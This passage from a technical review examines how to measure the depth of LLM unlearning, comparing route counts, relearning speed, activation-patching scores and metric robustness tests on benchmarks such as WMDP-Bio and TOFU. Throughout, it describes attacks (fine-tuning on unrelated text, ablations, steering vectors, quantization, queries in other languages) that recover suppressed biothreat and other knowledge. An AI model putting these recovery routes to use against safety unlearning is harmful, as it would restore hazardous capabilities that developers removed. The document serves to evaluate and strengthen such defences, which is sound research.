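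For a single model, an evaluator could make a grid of questions and attacks and see whether the attacks recover the same answers, though easy questions would still make unrelated attacks look similar. Blocking one route and seeing whether the others still work would be a more direct test, but Che and colleagues did not try it. Their analysis is more useful for choosing a varied set of attacks than for counting routes. It suggests an evaluator with time for only three or four attacks should choose them from different families.

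### Damage that looks like depth

TAR resists attack better than any other method in Che and colleagues' table, but the model's conversation score fell from 0.78 to 0.12, and they found that it often struggled to write fluently. The best attack recovers only 0.19 of the gap, so a count at any higher threshold would be zero, making TAR look like the deepest unlearning despite this damage.

Their unlearning score subtracts the drop in general ability from the drop in WMDP-Bio accuracy, then divides by the drop in WMDP-Bio accuracy that would bring the original model to chance. An ideal method would score 1. TAR lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy by 0.42 and general ability by 0.38, which gives (0.42 − 0.38)/0.45, or 0.09. GradDiff scored 0.17, RMU 0.84 and RR 0.96.

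*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports similar damage from a version of TAR that trains models to refuse harmful requests. This version made the worst attack somewhat less effective, but the model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Failure to follow the answer format accounted for 8 percentage points of that drop, and wrong answers accounted for the rest.

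Repeated sampling can be misleading in the same way. On WMDP-Bio, Reisizadeh and colleagues found no leakage from a model treated with NPO, no matter how many answers they sampled. The model was writing gibberish, and when they added "I don't know" as a fifth option, the model chose it more than 90% of the time. But Łucki and colleagues used ablations to recover nearly half of what NPO had suppressed, so finding no leakage in sampled answers is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

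Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They taught a model the postcodes of invented people, then used a form of gradient ascent to remove some of the postcodes. When asked for a removed postcode, the model typically produced nonsense. Yet the scores it gave to possible next characters still identified up to 97% of the removed postcodes, because unlearning had pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the ranking.

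Some of that information may come from the unlearning itself, which had to train on the postcodes to suppress them. Hu and colleagues could test this by running the same unlearning procedure on a model that had never learned the postcodes. If the right characters ended up at the bottom there too, the route would be recovering information that unlearning had added, rather than information it had failed to remove, though the postcodes would be exposed in either case.

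Attacks can also damage a model's general ability. When Hossain and colleagues trained a Qwen model only to comply with harmful requests, its MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model has probably lost much of the ability that would make its answers useful, even though it may seem dangerous because it no longer refuses. Hossain and colleagues therefore count an attack only if it lowers the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth.

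Counting routes requires a similar limit on how much unlearning may damage general ability. If the damage exceeds that limit, failed attacks reveal little about what the model still knows, and the evaluator should report the test as inconclusive instead of reporting a count of zero.

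## Relearning speed

Further training was the most effective kind of attack in Che and colleagues' tests. Evaluators can also measure how deeply a model has unlearned a capability by how much further training it takes to bring the capability back. They can do this without deciding which routes are independent.

The evaluator chooses a target, such as regaining 90% of the accuracy lost in unlearning, and trains the model until it gets there. The cost is a number of steps, examples or tokens, where a step is one update of the weights from a batch of examples. This number means little on its own, because any model can learn biology from enough biology papers. The reference model therefore has to reach the same target with the same training. If N is the number of steps a model needs, the measure is

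N_unlearned / N_reference.

A ratio near 0 means most of the knowledge was still in the weights. A ratio near 1 means the unlearned model had no head start over one that never had the knowledge.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models on English Wikipedia and used RMU to suppress biology in one of them. That model needed 50 steps of retraining to predict biology articles as well as a model trained on everything. A model trained without articles on biology and neighboring subjects needed 350, which gives a ratio of 0.14. The full training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology. Retraining used the equivalent of two thirds of that amount for the filtered model and a tenth for the RMU model.

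### Recovery or fresh learning

If the training data include the forgotten facts, the model may be learning them again rather than recovering facts still stored in its weights. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, pointed out that studies of relearning time had no reliable baseline for telling the two apart. They proposed retraining the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others.

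Suppose a model has unlearned the dates of several hundred events. The evaluator trains it on four fifths of the dates and asks about the rest. The model can't infer from the date of the Moon landing that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, so if it can now give that year, it must have kept the information through unlearning. Under Deeb and Roger's strict standard for removal, the weights after unlearning should not differ in any predictable way from the weights the model would have if the true year were 1949.

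They tested RMU, GradDiff and training on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing. On facts from pretraining, the unlearned models regained at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. This percentage is a little higher than the share of above-chance accuracy recovered, because guessing also gets some answers right. If the original model scored 70% on four-option questions, guessing would already give 36% of its accuracy, and a model with 88% of its accuracy would have recovered 81% of the accuracy above chance.

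Results differed for invented birthdays that the model had learned in a late round of fine-tuning. RMU still left most of them recoverable, but the other two methods kept recovery below 35%, not far above guessing. Deeb and Roger therefore warn that tests on fine-tuned facts may overstate how well unlearning works, which is a concern for TOFU. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) supports this, reporting that fine-tuned knowledge collapsed much faster than pretrained knowledge during unlearning in models that handle both images and text.

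Retraining on questions can also help a model guess, as Feng and colleagues found on TOFU. Deeb and Roger ruled this out for the birthdays by retraining a model that had never been trained on any of them, which scored at most 31.2%. WMDP-Bio is more vulnerable. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so a model could gain 21 points over guessing without any knowledge of biology. Training on deliberately false biology also often raised the scores of models that had never been trained on real biology. The researchers attribute this to biology-like text helping a model exploit patterns in the questions. Deeb and Roger's result does not depend on WMDP, since they found the same recovery for dates of historical events.

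Training on unrelated text almost entirely avoids the problem of fresh learning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) defines the ideal outcome as one where a model retrained without the forget set gets no better at the forgotten material after such training. In practice, unlearned models often do get better at it.

### How quickly capabilities return

Che and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks each used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. For every method that preserved the model's general ability, the best of these attacks raised WMDP-Bio accuracy by more than 30 points. A single step on 64 examples added over 25 points for six of the eight methods. One small update could not teach a model a field of biology, so this is strong evidence of suppression even without a reference model. TAR was the exception, with only one of nine fine-tuning attacks adding more than 10 points, but TAR had badly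 damaged the model.

In August 2026, the researcher who had ablated directions in six unlearned Llama models also fine-tuned those models on grade-school math problems. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP-Bio.

| Method | Before | After | Rise in points | Gap recovered | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | 41.4 | 0.92 | −3.3 |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0% | 57.8% | 23.8 | 0.61 | −5.9 |
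| GradDiff | 26.4% | 54.1% | 27.7 | 0.59 | +29.8 |
| NPO | 26.8% | 49.3% | 22.5 | 0.48 | −1.8 |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2% | 44.3% | 17.1 | 0.37 | +2.4 |
| IDK-AP | 35.2% | 40.4% | 5.2 | 0.14 | −6.2 |

Arithmetic problems contain no virology. RMU's result is especially clear because nearly all the biology knowledge returned while general knowledge fell slightly. Models trained with the two ILU methods, which are designed to withstand fine-tuning, regained less of the suppressed knowledge than models trained with the unprotected versions, but they still regained a lot.

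GradDiff's result has another explanation. Before the fine-tuning, the model's MMLU score was 24.9%, no better than guessing, and the mathematics training more than doubled it. The training restored the model's general ability, and the biology score rose with it. The NPO-ILU model wrote incoherent text, so its rise may reflect a change in which answer letter it outputs most often. IDK-AP resisted relearning best and had also recovered little under ablation, but its MMLU score was only 47.3% before the fine-tuning. The results include accuracy only at the end of training, so they show how much of the capability came back but not how fast.

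Unlearning methods vary in how well they withstand further training. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) reports that training on 400 general instruction-following examples raised the attack success rate against its own method to about 40%, and concludes that the method suppresses harmful capabilities without fully erasing them. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that the JensUn++ method remains effective after the model trains on retain-set data, though retraining on other forgotten facts would be a harder test.

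Image classifiers are small enough that researchers can train a true reference model. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) had a classifier unlearn 500 unusual pictures of airplanes. Its accuracy on them fell to about 50%, the same as the reference model's. The researchers then trained both models on the retain set, which contains none of the forgotten pictures. The unlearned model's accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100% with several unlearning methods, while the reference model's stayed at 50%. The two models did not differ in this way on typical airplanes, because a model can recognize those from other airplanes. A relearning test therefore needs forgotten examples that the reference model cannot recognize from the retain set alone.

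Two models can also give the same answers and relearn at very different speeds. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on English and Korean and a reference model on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the reference model's output probabilities in both languages, until the two were almost indistinguishable. But over 500 steps of training on Korean, the bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the reference model learned it. A third model, which started from random weights and learned to copy the same outputs, was about as slow as the reference model. The bilingual model's faster relearning must therefore have come from its old weights, and comparing outputs on the English and Korean texts could not have revealed it.

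### Dominant and minor components

Xiao and colleagues, who trace fast relearning to the dominant directions that unlearning mainly changes, compared activations on forget-set text before unlearning (h_o), after unlearning (h_u) and after retraining (h_r). For a direction v, the share of the change that retraining reverses is

((h_u − h_r)·v) / ((h_u − h_o)·v),

which is 1 if the activations have returned to where they started. The pattern was the same for gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and MLP Breaking, a method that pushes the outputs of feed-forward layers away from their original directions.

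Changes along minor directions reverse more slowly, and Xiao and colleagues argue that some may never reverse. Minor directions reflect the peculiarities of single texts, so the examples in a batch push the weights in different ways that mostly cancel, whereas they all push the same way along dominant directions, which reflect what texts on a topic have in common. Let ρ be the share of a direction's variance that texts on the same topic have in common. The signal-to-noise ratio for a batch of B examples is roughly √(Bρ/(1 − ρ)). With 16 examples, this is 4 if ρ is 0.5 but only 0.4 if ρ is 0.01.

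Their remedy, minor component unlearning, subtracts the average direction and the most dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so training must work mostly through the minor components. The method did little for RMU on its own, so the more informative test combines MLP Breaking with a filter on the training updates. Xiao and colleagues retrained each model on four fifths of the forgotten questions, as Deeb and Roger had, and tested it on the rest. As a control, they also excluded the same number of random or middle-ranked directions. The original Llama 3.1 scored 57.6% on the cybersecurity questions and 64.0% on the biology questions.

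| Directions excluded from the loss | Cybersecurity after relearning | Biology after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 29.7% |
| Random | 37.6% | 29.7% |
| Middle-ranked | 36.9% | 29.3% |
| Dominant | 31.6% | 26.4% |

Excluding the dominant directions was the only change that made much difference. The models started from different scores after unlearning, but the advantage remained when Xiao and colleagues compared versions that had forgotten equally well. Relearning brought the cybersecurity score of these versions to 38.9% without minor component unlearning and 32.6% with it. A stronger attack trains the model to restore its original activations on the known questions. It raised the score to 58.6% after unlearning by gradient ascent, slightly above the original, but only to 28.7% after minor component unlearning.

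The test sets were small, with about 41 held-out questions on cybersecurity and 29 on biology, so the differences of three or four points in biology are weak evidence. A rival technique, which makes the model less sensitive to small changes in its weights, did better on cybersecurity (28.5%) but worse on biology (31.4%) when combined with the same base method, so geometry is probably not the whole explanation. Retraining ran for 100 passes through the known questions, so a biology score near chance suggests more than a short delay in relearning. But Xiao and colleagues did not test quantization or adversarial inputs, so either might still recover the capability.

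### Models built to relearn slowly

Most of the models that relearn slowest were made by changing pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats. Their stronger filter discarded 8% to 9% of the documents. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers, whereas earlier safeguards failed within a few hundred steps at most. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text also did not raise their scores, although it quickly undid the effect of a method that scrambles activations on hazardous text.

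O'Brien and colleagues released these models along with an unfiltered one of the same design, which gives researchers something close to the reference model that WMDP-Bio lacks. They can apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered model, then compare its relearning speed with a filtered model's.

Shilov and colleagues leave the biology in the training data but confine it to a small part of the network. They reserve one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer. Articles labeled as biology can change only those parts, which the developer sets to zero after training. Biology that the labels miss also tends to end up there. The resulting model needed 350 steps to relearn biology, as many as the strictly filtered model. A weakly filtered model, whose filter removed only the articles labeled as biology, needed 325. However, Shilov and colleagues' model was slightly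 worse at general text. When they stopped training a weakly filtered model early so that it was equally weak at general text, the two relearned biology at similar rates in the later stages. Their models are also tiny by current standards, at 254 million parameters.

Lee, Foote and colleagues suppress the capability in an existing model, damage all its weights by shrinking them and adding noise, and then train the damaged model to copy the suppressed model as it was before the damage. More damage makes relearning slower, but the repair takes more compute. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and took 60% to 80% as much compute.

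*DETER* (2026) filters a subject out of the pretraining data and also actively suppresses it during pretraining. At every model size, this more than doubled resistance to later fine-tuning compared with filtering alone. The filtered model is the natural reference here because it never saw the subject and so has no knowledge of it to remove. The suppressed model's extra resistance may be useful for safety, but it is not a sign of more complete removal. A ratio well above 1 suggests that training has added an obstacle to learning.

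### Comparison with the route count

Relearning speed has a natural scale, since steps and tokens translate into computing time and data. It also covers changes to the weights, which tests that use questions or steering vectors miss. But the numbers are hard to compare between studies. O'Brien and colleagues used 10,000 steps, about 29 times Shilov and colleagues' 350, but only about three times as many tokens on the forgotten subject, because the batch sizes differed so much.

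The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, also matters. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method meant to make fine-tuning harder. After trying many learning rates and training lengths, they found settings that brought the RepNoise model's accuracy as high as fine-tuning brought the original model's. Anyone who had tried only one setting might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Lee, Foote and colleagues therefore train at several learning rates and report the fastest relearning at each point. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026), which proposes a score of this kind, treats the choice of learning rate as a trade-off between sensitivity and computation.

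Further training is a route, so a model that relearns much faster than the reference model has a route count of at least one. The two measures should agree at the extremes. If the knowledge is gone, the relearning ratio is close to 1 and no route works better than it does on the reference model. If one fragile mechanism hides all the knowledge, a few training steps will disable it, and many kinds of input and steering vector probably will too. Even then, the count may be one or several hundred, depending on the criterion for independence.

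Slow relearning does not guarantee a low count. Deeb and Roger expect their test to fail if a model hides each fact in a different place, because retraining on some facts would then leave the others hidden. Suppose such a model blocks each fact separately, but only when the question is in English. Retraining on some facts in English would not recover the others, but asking in Hindi would recover them all. The model would look deeply unlearned by relearning speed, even though it still had an open route to the facts.

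Deeb and Roger tried to build a model with such fine-grained hiding. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then hid some of them by training only the second half, while training it to keep other birthdays. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of them quickly raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. So the test can work when hiding is selective, at least when all of it happens in the same layers.

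O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models are a less clear case of disagreement. They relearn very slowly, but they answer questions about biological threats well when the prompt includes a passage containing the answer. That route would work on any model that can read, so it does not belong in the count. It still matters for misuse.

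## Testing whether a depth score can be trusted

Route counts, probes, attacks and relearning tests can rank the same models differently, and researchers can't tell which ranking is right because they can't directly check how much knowledge an unlearned model retains. But they can build models whose knowledge they control and check whether a metric gives the right result on those.

### Faithfulness and robustness

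*Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) describes an early test of this kind. It scores many unlearned models, attacks them, scores them again, and checks how well the two sets of scores correlate. The most stable metric was extraction strength, which is high when a model needs only the start of an answer to produce the rest. But a metric can be stable and still measure the wrong thing, or nothing at all if it gives every model the same score.

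*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala et al., 2025) therefore tests metrics for two properties. A metric is faithful if it gives higher scores to models that have learned the facts than to models that haven't. It is robust if its scores remain reliable when someone later changes the model.

The faithfulness test used 60 copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters, trained on versions of TOFU. Thirty were trained on the facts about the 20 authors in the forget set, presented as the original questions and answers, as paraphrases or as biographies. The other thirty were not trained on those facts, but some were trained on the same questions with wrong answers, or on biographies of real celebrities, so that a metric could not succeed just by recognizing the format. Faithfulness is the probability that a metric scores a random model from the first group higher than a random model from the second,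 known as the AUC. A metric that scores models at random has an expected AUC of 0.5.

A metric's robustness can be tested by changing unlearned models in two ways and measuring the score again. The first is quantization, which *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) recommends as a test. Quantization adds no knowledge, so a good metric's score should stay the same. The second is one round of training on the forget set, which should raise the score only as much as it does for the reference model. A larger rise suggests that the metric missed knowledge that was already there.

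Let m be the score before quantization and m′ the score after it, where a higher score means more knowledge. Dorna and colleagues' measure of stability penalizes a rise but not a fall. Lee and colleagues penalize both, because rounding can damage a model's writing and lower its score without removing any knowledge. Their formula is

Q = 1 − |m′ − m| / (|m′| + |m|).

For relearning they use

R = 1 − |Δu − Δr| / (|Δu| + |Δr|),

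where Δu and Δr are the changes in the unlearned model's score and the reference model's. If the first rises by 0.3 and the second by 0.1, R is 0.5. If one rises and the other falls, R is 0 however small the changes are, so a metric that hardly moves can still do badly. The overall robustness is the harmonic mean of Q and R, which is low if either one is low.

Both teams exclude models that lost more than 20% of their general utility. They also exclude models that the metric being tested does not classify as unlearned, so they test each metric on a different set of models.

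A bigger limitation is that neither group of thirty includes a model with a suppressed capability. The models in the first group know the facts and were never trained to hide them. A metric could separate the two groups perfectly and still miss every fact that unlearning had hidden. Only the robustness tests use unlearned models, and they can reveal only the knowledge that rounding or retraining brings back. Dorna and colleagues also tried reading answers from a middle layer, but they dropped the test because the readings were so poor that nearly every metric got a perfect score.

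### The Unlearning Depth Score

Lee and colleagues' Unlearning Depth Score (UDS) is a good example for these tests because it is based on the model's internal activations and is clearly defined. It uses activation patching, in which researchers run one model, replace its activations at some layer with another model's, and see how the output changes. The score uses three models: the original (which has learned the facts), the reference model and the unlearned model.

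In the first stage, the researchers give the original model a forget-set question with its correct answer. At one layer, they take the positions where the original model predicts the answer's key words and replace its activations there with the reference model's. They record how far the average log-probability of those words falls. A large drop means the original model's activations at that layer carry information that the reference model's lack. The researchers repeat this for every layer and ignore layers where the drop is 0.05 or less.

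The second stage repeats the procedure with the unlearned model's activations. If unlearning has removed the fact, these should lower the probability as much as the reference model's activations did. If the fact is still there, the original model's later layers can use it, and the probability hardly falls. The layer erasure ratio is the second drop divided by the first, clipped to between 0 and 1.

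The score for one question is the average of these ratios, weighted by the first-stage drops:

UDS = Σ(first drop × ratio) / Σ(first drop).

A score of 0 means the fact is intact, and 1 means it is as absent as in the reference model. The model's score is the average over all questions.

The table shows some of the layers for one question about an invented author who writes historical fiction. The model had learned to prefer "I don't know" to the right answer. The last column comes from the logit lens, an older technique that feeds each layer's activations directly into the original model's output layer.

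| Layer | First drop | Second drop | Erasure ratio | Ratio from the logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 | 1.000 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 | 1.000 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 | 1.000 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 | 0.254 |

Across these five layers, the second drops that count add up to 0.862 and the first drops add up to 4.249, a ratio of 0.20. Including the remaining layers gives a score of 0.209, so most of the fact is still there. The logit lens gives 0.801, which would indicate almost complete erasure. Unlearning apparently moved the information into a form that the output layer can't read directly but the layers in between can still use.

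The last two layers in the table carry 71% of the weight, so a score meant to show how far erasure reaches into the model depends heavily on the layers nearest the output.

As a check, Lee and colleagues scored models that had seen only part of the forget set. At one billion parameters, the original model scored 0.002, a model that had missed a tenth of the forget set scored 0.153, and one that had missed half scored 0.496. The model that had missed all of it scored 1.000, but only because it was the reference model. At eight billion parameters, the two middle scores were 0.101 and 0.455. The score therefore rises with the number of facts a model never learned, but the check doesn't cover facts that a model learned and then hid.

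Scores for single questions can also show where unlearning worked. In one model trained to answer "I don't know", yes-or-no questions averaged 0.624, while questions whose answers were names, book titles or other things averaged 0.05 or less. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" partly contradicts a "yes" but has no connection with a book title. There were only 21 yes-or-no questions, so the exact figure is uncertain.

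### Twenty metrics compared

Lee and colleagues ran both tests on UDS and 19 other metrics. They measured faithfulness on 60 models similar to those of Dorna and colleagues, and robustness on 150 models produced by eight unlearning methods.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Robustness | Quantization | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDS | 0.971 | 0.932 | 0.968 | 0.900 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.879 | 0.959 | 0.812 |
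| Extraction strength | 0.891 | 0.859 | 0.970 | 0.770 |
| Truth ratio | 0.947 | 0.379 | 0.996 | 0.234 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | 0.722 | 0.333 | 0.934 | 0.203 |
| Representational similarity (CKA) | 0.648 | 0.026 | 0.997 | 0.013 |

CKA compares how two models arrange the same texts in their activation spaces. It did worst because unlearning can rearrange the activations without removing knowledge, and even brief training rearranges them again. ROUGE failed mostly on relearning, because one round of training brought the forgotten answers back much faster than the reference model could learn them. The low ROUGE scores before that training were therefore misleading.

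UDS's lead over the logit lens is less certain. With 30 models in each group, an AUC of this size has a standard error of roughly 0.02 to 0.04, so a gap of 0.044 could be due to chance. The models are also not independent, since many are pairs of checkpoints from the same training run. The gap between UDS and CKA is far too large to be due to chance.

All of these results come from TOFU and a model with one billion parameters. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests of 13 metrics on a model that handles images as well as text, and the ranking was very different. ROUGE came second, up from eighth of 12 in Dorna and colleagues' tests. The truth ratio scored 0.992 on relearning, compared with 0.43 in those tests. A metric that passes on TOFU therefore needs testing again before anyone relies on it for another kind of model or knowledge.

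Chen and colleagues' study also shows why a score needs testing before it is used to rank methods. They combined the results of many attacks and probes into a single robustness score for unlearned models. The reference model scored 0.776, and the model that had learned the facts and never unlearned them scored almost the same, 0.759. A score that barely distinguishes those two models is of little use for comparing the ones in between. The highest score, 0.881, went to gradient ascent, which had reduced the model's utility to 0.066.

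UDS sets every ratio above 1 to 1, so it cannot distinguish a model that matches the reference model from one that unlearning has pushed well past it. This difference can matter a lot. When Dorna and colleagues ranked eight methods by forgetting and utility, GradDiff came first, but it came last when they also counted how closely each model resembled the reference model.

Patching can also make obstructed knowledge look as if it has been removed. If someone patches an RMU model's junk-filled activations into the original model, the right answer will become unlikely whether or not the knowledge survives. Łucki and colleagues' ablations showed that it can survive almost intact. In effect, UDS tests a single route, decoding the activations through the original model's later layers. Ablating the junk before patching would be a useful additional test.

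Finally, the score needs a reference model, which WMDP-Bio lacks. Lee and colleagues suggest running only the second stage and averaging the drops over all layers. On their 150 models, this produced almost the same ranking as the full score (rank correlation 0.994). The result no longer runs from 0 to 1, so it can compare models but cannot show how close any of them is to complete removal.

### Does the geometry of activations predict recovery?

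*The Geometry of Ignorance* proposes a score that needs neither a reference model nor an attack. The researchers take the model's activation for a question about a subject and subtract its activation for the same question with the names changed, such as "Alex Ryden" for "Harry Potter". The difference should reflect what the model associates with the name. They split the questions into ten batches, find the average direction of the differences in each batch, and compute the mean squared distance between those directions. The score is 0 if the ten directions agree and 2 if they are orthogonal. The idea is that knowledge of the subject shifts activations in a consistent direction, so a higher score suggests the model knows less.

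In all ten models tested, the scatter was lower for Harry Potter than for TOFU's invented authors, whom none of the models had learned about. But the Harry Potter questions share a subject and many names, while the 100 TOFU questions were sampled at random and cover dozens of authors. Removing dozens of different names could scatter the directions even in a model that had learned about every author. Dorna and colleagues' two groups of models would settle whether knowledge explains the difference, because the questions would be the same and only the knowledge would differ.

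A second experiment tested whether geometry predicts recovery after unlearning. It covered five unlearning methods, three models and three subjects, with four kinds of test on each unlearned model. Membership inference uses a model's probabilities to estimate whether a text was in its training data. The table gives rank correlations between the geometric measures and each test's success across 44 or 45 models.

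| Test | Correlation with scatter | Strongest correlation among nine measures |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | −0.51 | −0.51 |
| Optimized text added to the question | −0.06 | −0.51 |
| Steering | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| Membership inference | 0.04 | 0.29 |

Scatter is therefore related to only one of the four tests. Other measures correlated moderately with steering and optimized text, but with different signs. Steering worked better when the differences spread over more directions, while examples in the prompt worked less well when there was more scatter. The paper suggests that steering works better because it has more directions to exploit, but does not test this. None of the correlations with membership inference was significant.

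Only the link with examples in the prompt stayed significant when the researchers kept just the 26 or 27 models that had forgotten the subject and retained other knowledge. Even that link is weaker than it looks, because there was hardly any recovery to predict. With examples added, models gave between three fewer and two more correct answers out of 25. The paper also reports a correlation of −0.85 for one measure at one layer with optimized text, but that figure comes from 11 models and is among the strongest of 4,224 combinations, so it probably overstates the strength of the relationship.

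The results for gradient ascent are hard to reconcile with the theory. In a Llama 3 model that had unlearned Harry Potter, steering recovered nothing, yet the scatter barely changed, from 0.59 to 0.53. In a Qwen model, the scatter fell from 0.53 to 0.28. If low scatter indicated knowledge, the Qwen model would have contained more knowledge of Harry Potter after unlearning than before. Perhaps the knowledge remained but no longer reached the model's output, but testing this would require a reference model. For now, the geometry does not predict recovery well enough to replace the attacks.

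### Putting a route count through the same tests

No study seems to have tested a route count in this way. Dorna and colleagues' 60 models would make a good start, but the gap recovered has no meaning for a model that has not unlearned anything. An evaluator can fix this by measuring each route against the reference model:

g = (A_route − A_reference) / (A_original − A_reference).

The count should then be high for models that have learned the facts and zero for the others.

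The harder and more important test needs a third group of models, which contain the facts but don't output them. The evaluator could make one by freezing a model that contains the facts and training a small add-on to block the answers. Removing the add-on restores the original model exactly, so the evaluator can be sure the facts are still there. Some add-ons could block every language, and others only some. If an add-on leaves one, three or five languages open, the count should rise accordingly, just as UDS tracked the share of facts that a model had missed.

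The test should also include ordinary unlearned models produced by several families of methods. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that methods such as GradDiff and NPO generally resist relearning better than methods that misdirect activations, such as RMU. A count that works on one family might fail on another. The test should also include a few deliberately damaged models, to check that the evaluator reports them as inconclusive rather than scoring them zero.

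The evaluator should fix the panel of routes in advance and must use the same panel for every model. It could include several question formats, at least two languages and scripts, steering vectors within a norm budget, ablations, and further training on unrelated text. It should exclude quantization and training on the forget set, because these are the robustness tests used to check the count, and including them would make that check partly circular.

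One way the score can fail is by poorly separating the suppressed models from the reference models. The AUC can understate this failure because many models may have a count of zero, and it treats a tie between a suppressed model and a reference model as half a success. If every reference model gets zero and so do 12 of 30 suppressed models, the AUC is (18 + 12/2)/30, or 0.8, even though the evaluator has missed 40% of the suppressed models.

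The score would also fail if the count jumped after quantization. If it goes from zero to three, the zero was wrong. Lee and colleagues' formula gives Q = 0 for that change and 0.95 for a rise from 10 to 11. Because it is so sensitive when counts are small, reporting the raw change as well would help. The ranking of models should also stay the same after a modest change in the threshold and, for counts based on directions, after an invertible change of coordinates.

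The last test is whether the count helps predict how well a new attack will work. An evaluator could take Che and colleagues' 65 models, count the routes that ten of the eleven attacks open in each, and use the count to predict how well the eleventh does. If the best single attack among the ten predicts this just as accurately, counting has added nothing. The eleventh attack should be of a different kind from the others, since similar attacks predict one another well anyway.

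### Four invented models

This invented example shows how the measures can disagree. A model has learned 100 facts and answers 90 of them correctly. It scores 60% on a test of general ability where guessing scores 25%. Three copies go through unlearning, and a fourth model, the reference, is never trained on the facts.

In the first copy, one block hides 80 of the facts. In the second, eight blocks each hide a different ten. Both copies still answer ten questions correctly, the same number the reference model gets right by guessing. Unlearning has badly damaged the third copy, which answers none.

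The evaluator tries the same 12 routes on each model and counts two routes as independent if closing either one leaves the other working. The attack success rate is the share of the 100 facts that the strongest route recovers. Relearning is measured by the number of training steps on the facts that the model needs to get 82 right. The probe distinguishes true from false statements about facts outside its training set.

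| Measure | One block | Eight partial blocks | Damaged | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route count, τ = 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Route count, τ = 0.1 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack success rate | 82% | 20% | 2% | 10% |
| Relearning steps | 5 | 120 | 500 | 400 |
| Probe accuracy | 93% | 91% | 72% | 58% |
| General ability | 60% | 59% | 26% | 60% |

Nine of the 12 routes work on the model with one block, all by disabling that block. Closing one closes the rest, so they count as one independent route. This low count is falsely reassuring, because a single route recovers 0.9 of the gap. Five steps of training also disable the block, and the probe reads the activations without going through it.

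In the model with eight blocks, each working route disables one block and releases ten facts. That is 0.125 of the gap, so the count is eight at the lower threshold and zero at the higher one, the same as for a model that never saw the facts. Its attack success rate also looks fairly low because the table covers one route at a time, but someone who combined all eight routes would recover all 80 hidden facts. Relearning is slower than in the one-block model because training has to disable eight blocks. Only the probe gives nearly the same result for the one-block and eight-block models, because it bypasses the blocks.

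The damaged model looks at least as deeply unlearned as the reference model by route count, attack success rate and relearning steps. It relearns more slowly because it first has to recover the ability to write an answer. UDS would probably also rate it highly, since patching in damaged activations would make the right answers unlikely. But its general performance is close to chance, so the failed attacks are not evidence that the knowledge was removed. The probe is 14 points more accurate on the damaged model than on the reference model, which suggests that some of the knowledge is still there.

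Which of the first two models is safer depends on the attacker. Someone who finds one route by chance would recover little of the capability from the model with eight blocks. But that model is no safer than the one with a single block against a patient attacker who can combine routes.

### What a report of a route count must state

A count of eight means little without the choices that produced it. The table lists what an evaluator should report and gives possible entries for the model with eight partial blocks.

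| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | Every route tried, including those that failed | 12 routes: seven forms of question, three steering vectors and two ablations |
| Search budget | Attempts per route, and limits on computing time and vector length | 100 questions per route, one answer each; vectors at most twice the length of the shortest that works |
| Threshold | The gap a route must recover, with counts at several values | Eight routes at 0.1, none at 0.5 |
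| Independence criterion | When two routes count as one | Each still works after closing the other |
| Metric | How the evaluator scores answers and, for directions, what counts as orthogonal | Exact match on open questions; ordinary dot product |
| Controls | Results on the reference model and with random interventions | No route brings out more than 10 facts in the reference model |
| General ability | Scores before and after unlearning, and with each route | 60% before, 59% after, 58% to 60% with each route |
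| Strength per route | Gap recovered by each route, and by all of them together | 0.125 each, 1.0 together |

A count of zero needs the same entries, most importantly the size of the panel. Suppose an evaluator draws 12 routes at random from a large pool and none of them works. The evaluator can then be 95% confident only that no more than 22% of the pool works. Drawing 300 routes without a success would lower that limit to 1%. Neither limit covers routes that work only in combination.
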